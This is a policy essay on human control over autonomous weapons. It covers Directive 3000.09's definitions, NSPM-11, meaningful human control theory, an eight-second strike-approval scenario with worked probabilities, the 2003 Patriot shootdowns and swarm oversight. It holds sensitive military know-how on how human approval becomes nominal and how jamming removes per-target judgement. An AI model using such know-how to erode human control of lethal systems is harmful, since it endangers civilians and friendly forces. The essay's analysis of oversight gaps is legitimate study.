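The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on weapons that can pick their own targets. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. It doesn't use the phrase "human in the loop", and neither did earlier Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed autonomous weapons were prohibited.

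Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't define an appropriate level of judgement or say who decides it. The Pentagon kept this wording from the 2012 version and has made it central to the US position at the United Nations, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. Because the wording is vague, one rule can cover both a guided bomb and a missile-defence battery, but an official can also call almost any amount of judgement appropriate.

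The directive's definitions are more precise. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, identify and rank possible targets, and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack.

An operator can select a group of targets, but it has to be a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than any tank of a certain model. A CCA is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon if the pilot sends it against three launchers on the display, but an autonomous one if the order is to destroy any launcher of that model in the valley. In the hardest missions of the 2020 Munich trial, some of the simulated combat aircraft could choose targets within set areas, so a real American version would probably count as autonomous.

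Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. This review doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons or to some supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against objects such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

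On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text remains the safest guide.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is weaker than requiring human judgement over the use of force, because a pilot could meet this requirement by watching a strike go wrong and correcting only the next one. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained more continuity than change. Gallego (2026), a US senator, was more worried, and asked the defence secretary how the Pentagon would protect people if a quick rewrite cut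 back testing or human judgement. A Senate defence bill would write human judgement into law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill doesn't detail what that judgement would look like.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to describe the judgement that the policy leaves undefined. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people often use "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" interchangeably. The first phrase has a more developed theory, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, which held that people control their actions when they act from a process that responds to reasons and is their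 own.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One can test this by imagining a change in a fact that ought to matter. If an ambulance parks next to a missile launcher, a system that tracks the commander's reasons would hold fire or ask again. Either the software or a person can notice the ambulance, since the system includes both.

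The second condition, tracing, is that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand the system's abilities and possible effects, and that others can rightly hold them responsible for what it does. Some US Air Force pilots expect to feel responsible for a machine teammate, but that feeling isn't enough if they don't know how it can fail.

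By this account, a pilot's approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A weapon could meet both conditions without anyone approving its use at the last moment, or fail both even if a pilot has to press a button before it fires. The theory doesn't specify how many of the relevant reasons a system has to track, so it is more useful for finding a gap in control than for certifying a weapon.

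### Eight seconds to approve a strike

Suppose a CCA far ahead of the fighter finds a vehicle near a village. The pilot's display shows "missile launcher, 88%" and a prompt to approve a strike within eight seconds, before the vehicle disappears under trees.

The pilot would first need to know where the 88% comes from. Suppose one in ten vehicles of this size in the valley is a launcher, so the odds start at 1 to 9. The software has three clues (a radar shape, a heat pattern and a radio signal), and each is four times as common with launchers as with other vehicles. The software treats the clues as independent, so it multiplies the odds by 64, which gives 64 to 9, or 88%. But if the enemy uses heated decoys, the shape and the heat appear together and should count as a single clue. The correct odds are then 16 to 9, or 64%. The display would show 88% in both cases, and simulator participants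 coped badly with misleading scores of this kind.

Even a correct score covers only what the vehicle is. The law of war also requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, so the pilot needs to see the surroundings and know the weapon's likely effects. The pilot should also know what the CCA will do after approval, such as whether it will follow the vehicle into the village, and how long the pilot has to cancel.

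A pilot needs more than a "decline" button to be able to refuse a strike. The CCA should hold fire if the pilot doesn't answer. It should also accept a reply such as "look again", because a pilot who can only approve the strike or lose the target is under pressure to approve. A squadron that questions every refusal in the debrief, but never an approval, will also teach its pilots to approve.

Eight seconds is probably enough for one simple check. In a simulator, trained French aircrew took about six seconds to check one statement about a target's position and were still wrong a quarter of the time. But the time limit is partly a design choice. If the CCA had reported the vehicle when its score first reached 50%, the pilot might have had a minute to study it. The CCA could also track the vehicle and propose the strike again when it leaves the trees.

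Under Directive 3000.09, this CCA would be a semi-autonomous weapon if the pilot's approval counts as selecting the target. The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that supports informed decisions, so an interface that shows only a score might not comply. The directive sets no minimum time for the decision.

Before an autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials must verify that its interface and training have been shown to let operators exercise judgement. A semi-autonomous CCA still needs testing and trained operators, but it skips that review. The directive therefore requires less senior-level proof of human judgement where control depends on a pilot's approval. If pilots approve nearly everything because they have no time to check, a weapon classed as semi-autonomous is autonomous in practice.

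A high approval rate alone wouldn't show whether pilots are exercising control over weapons. Busy helicopter crews accepted most of the plans their software offered, perhaps because the plans were good enough. A test team would have to include bad proposals and count how many the pilots refuse.

The CCA in this example might also fail the tracing condition. Suppose its test engineers knew that heated decoys inflate the score, but nobody told the squadron. The pilot would then have approved the strike without knowing about a weakness that only the engineers understood.

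### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery got no reply from the Tornado's identification equipment. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so its crew lacked information about the wider airspace.

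The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew formally controlled the launch, but what they saw on their screen gave them a strong reason to fire and almost none to wait.

Soon afterwards, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the jet. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had detected what looked like a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, expecting to decide separately whether to fire. But the system was in an automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready, so the officer had unknowingly given the order that led it to fire.

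The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights, while the enemy had launched nine ballistic missile attacks. When real attacks are this rare, even software that seldom makes mistakes can be wrong about most of the threats it reports. If it mistook just one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would produce 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so a "missile" label would be right only 18% of the time. This isn't an estimate of the Patriot's error rate, because most flights never came near a battery.

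A fighter pilot would have some advantages over those crews. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming at them, whereas a pilot who hesitates over a distant launcher usually loses only an opportunity. A CCA that needs approval will not fire if the pilot doesn't respond, while the Patriot in automatic mode could fire without a further order. The pilot may also be able to compare the CCA's sensor data with data from other aircraft.

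But Patriot crews didn't have to fly a jet at the same time. The pilot also can't safely wait if the launcher is about to fire at the fighter. The two situations are closest when a pilot is asked to let a CCA shoot down a missile that seems to be heading for the pilot's own jet. The directive's exemption for defensive weapons might cover that case, as it probably would a Patriot battery defending a base. Senator Gallego's office says his questions to the Pentagon about the new directive included one about preventing friendly fire.

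### Control before the mission or at the moment of attack

One response to the Patriot shootdowns is to rely less on decisions made in the last minute. Commanders can exercise control before take-off, when they have maps, intelligence and legal advisers to consult. They might allow strikes on launchers inside one valley for 20 minutes, forbid attacks within a kilometre of the village, and choose a small warhead. Armies already accept something similar with cruise missiles, which can fly for an hour after someone chooses the target. Directive 3000.09 supports this kind of control by requiring a weapon to finish an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more human input.

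Supporters of prior control can also argue that a rushed approval does little good. Whether they are right depends on how many of the software's mistakes the pilot catches. Suppose, using the numbers from the earlier examples, that a CCA proposes 100 strikes, of which 88 are correct, and the pilot misjudges a quarter of both the correct and the wrong ones. The pilot then approves 66 correct strikes and three wrong ones, so the share of wrong strikes falls from 12% to about 4%. But the pilot sees the same pictures as the software and may be fooled by the same decoys. If the pilot catches only two of the 12 wrong proposals and still refuses 22 correct ones, 66 correct strikes and ten wrong ones are approved. The share of wrong strikes is then about 13%, slightly higher than the 12% without a pilot.

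Opponents reply that people writing a rule before take-off can describe a class of targets but can't judge a particular target. The launcher's crew may be surrendering, or a bus may have stopped beside the launcher. Human Rights Watch considers human judgement essential for complying with the law of war. Opponents can argue that if eight seconds is too short for that judgement, the pilot should have more time or the CCA shouldn't attack.

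| Question about the strike | Rules set before take-off | A pilot with eight seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Are launchers a permitted target in this valley? | Can settle it | Has no time to work it out |
| Is this vehicle a launcher? | Can only set a minimum score | Can check the picture, but may fall for the same decoy |
| Has a civilian just arrived? | Can't cover it unless the software can detect civilians | May notice, if the display shows the surroundings |
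| Is the target still worth the risk? | Can set a limit in advance | Knows how the mission is going, but can barely weigh it |

Prior control is better for the first question and a pilot is better for the third, so neither can replace the other. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) likewise lists human control alongside design limits and oversight throughout a system's life. Prior control is most convincing where little can change between decision and impact, as with a warship at sea or a radar in an empty desert. Near a village, the opponents have the better argument, because the most important facts may be only a minute old.

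Prior control also fails if people ignore the rules or the software changes after the rules are written. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, October 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's report in which officials said that AI weapons and projects didn't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. Under the directive, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change enough to fall outside the original approval. Officials would have to decide which of the overnight updates that Lieutenant Colonel Jensen hopes for need that review.

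### What a person can oversee in a swarm

A centralised swarm has a single plan that a person can inspect and stop, but one approval can cover more strikes than the pilot has time to check. If the planning software proposes 12 strikes and the pilot has 30 seconds, that leaves two and a half seconds for each target. A swarm avatar with a single approval button could even hide the number of targets from the pilot.

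The most important decision here happens in the planning software, not in the aircraft that drops the bomb. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, and that the directive should explicitly cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. This makes sense for a cockpit planning agent, because officials who assessed each CCA separately could find that every aircraft attacks only the targets it receives and miss that no person chose them.

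In a decentralised swarm, the choice of target can emerge from many small reactions. For example, one aircraft detects heat, its neighbours turn towards the source, and the nearest one attacks. There may be no single plan to approve, so human control is mostly prior control, limited to the area, the time, the permitted targets and the order to return. Responsibility for an attack is also harder to trace, because the engineer who wrote the rules for keeping distance may not have foreseen it, and the pilot who launched the swarm may not understand those rules.

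The directive classifies swarms the same way as other weapons. A swarm that a pilot sends against one particular column of tanks can count as semi-autonomous, however its members coordinate, but if it may attack any tank it finds, it is autonomous and would normally need senior review.

Designers could let a swarm search by its own rules but release weapons only after a person has approved each target. This would restore human judgement, but it requires a dependable radio link. The 2012 version of the directive explicitly required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version omits that sentence, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies the rule. An enemy could therefore stop such a swarm from attacking new targets by jamming its radio link. A commander who wants the swarm to keep attacking while jammed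 must accept that nobody will judge each target.
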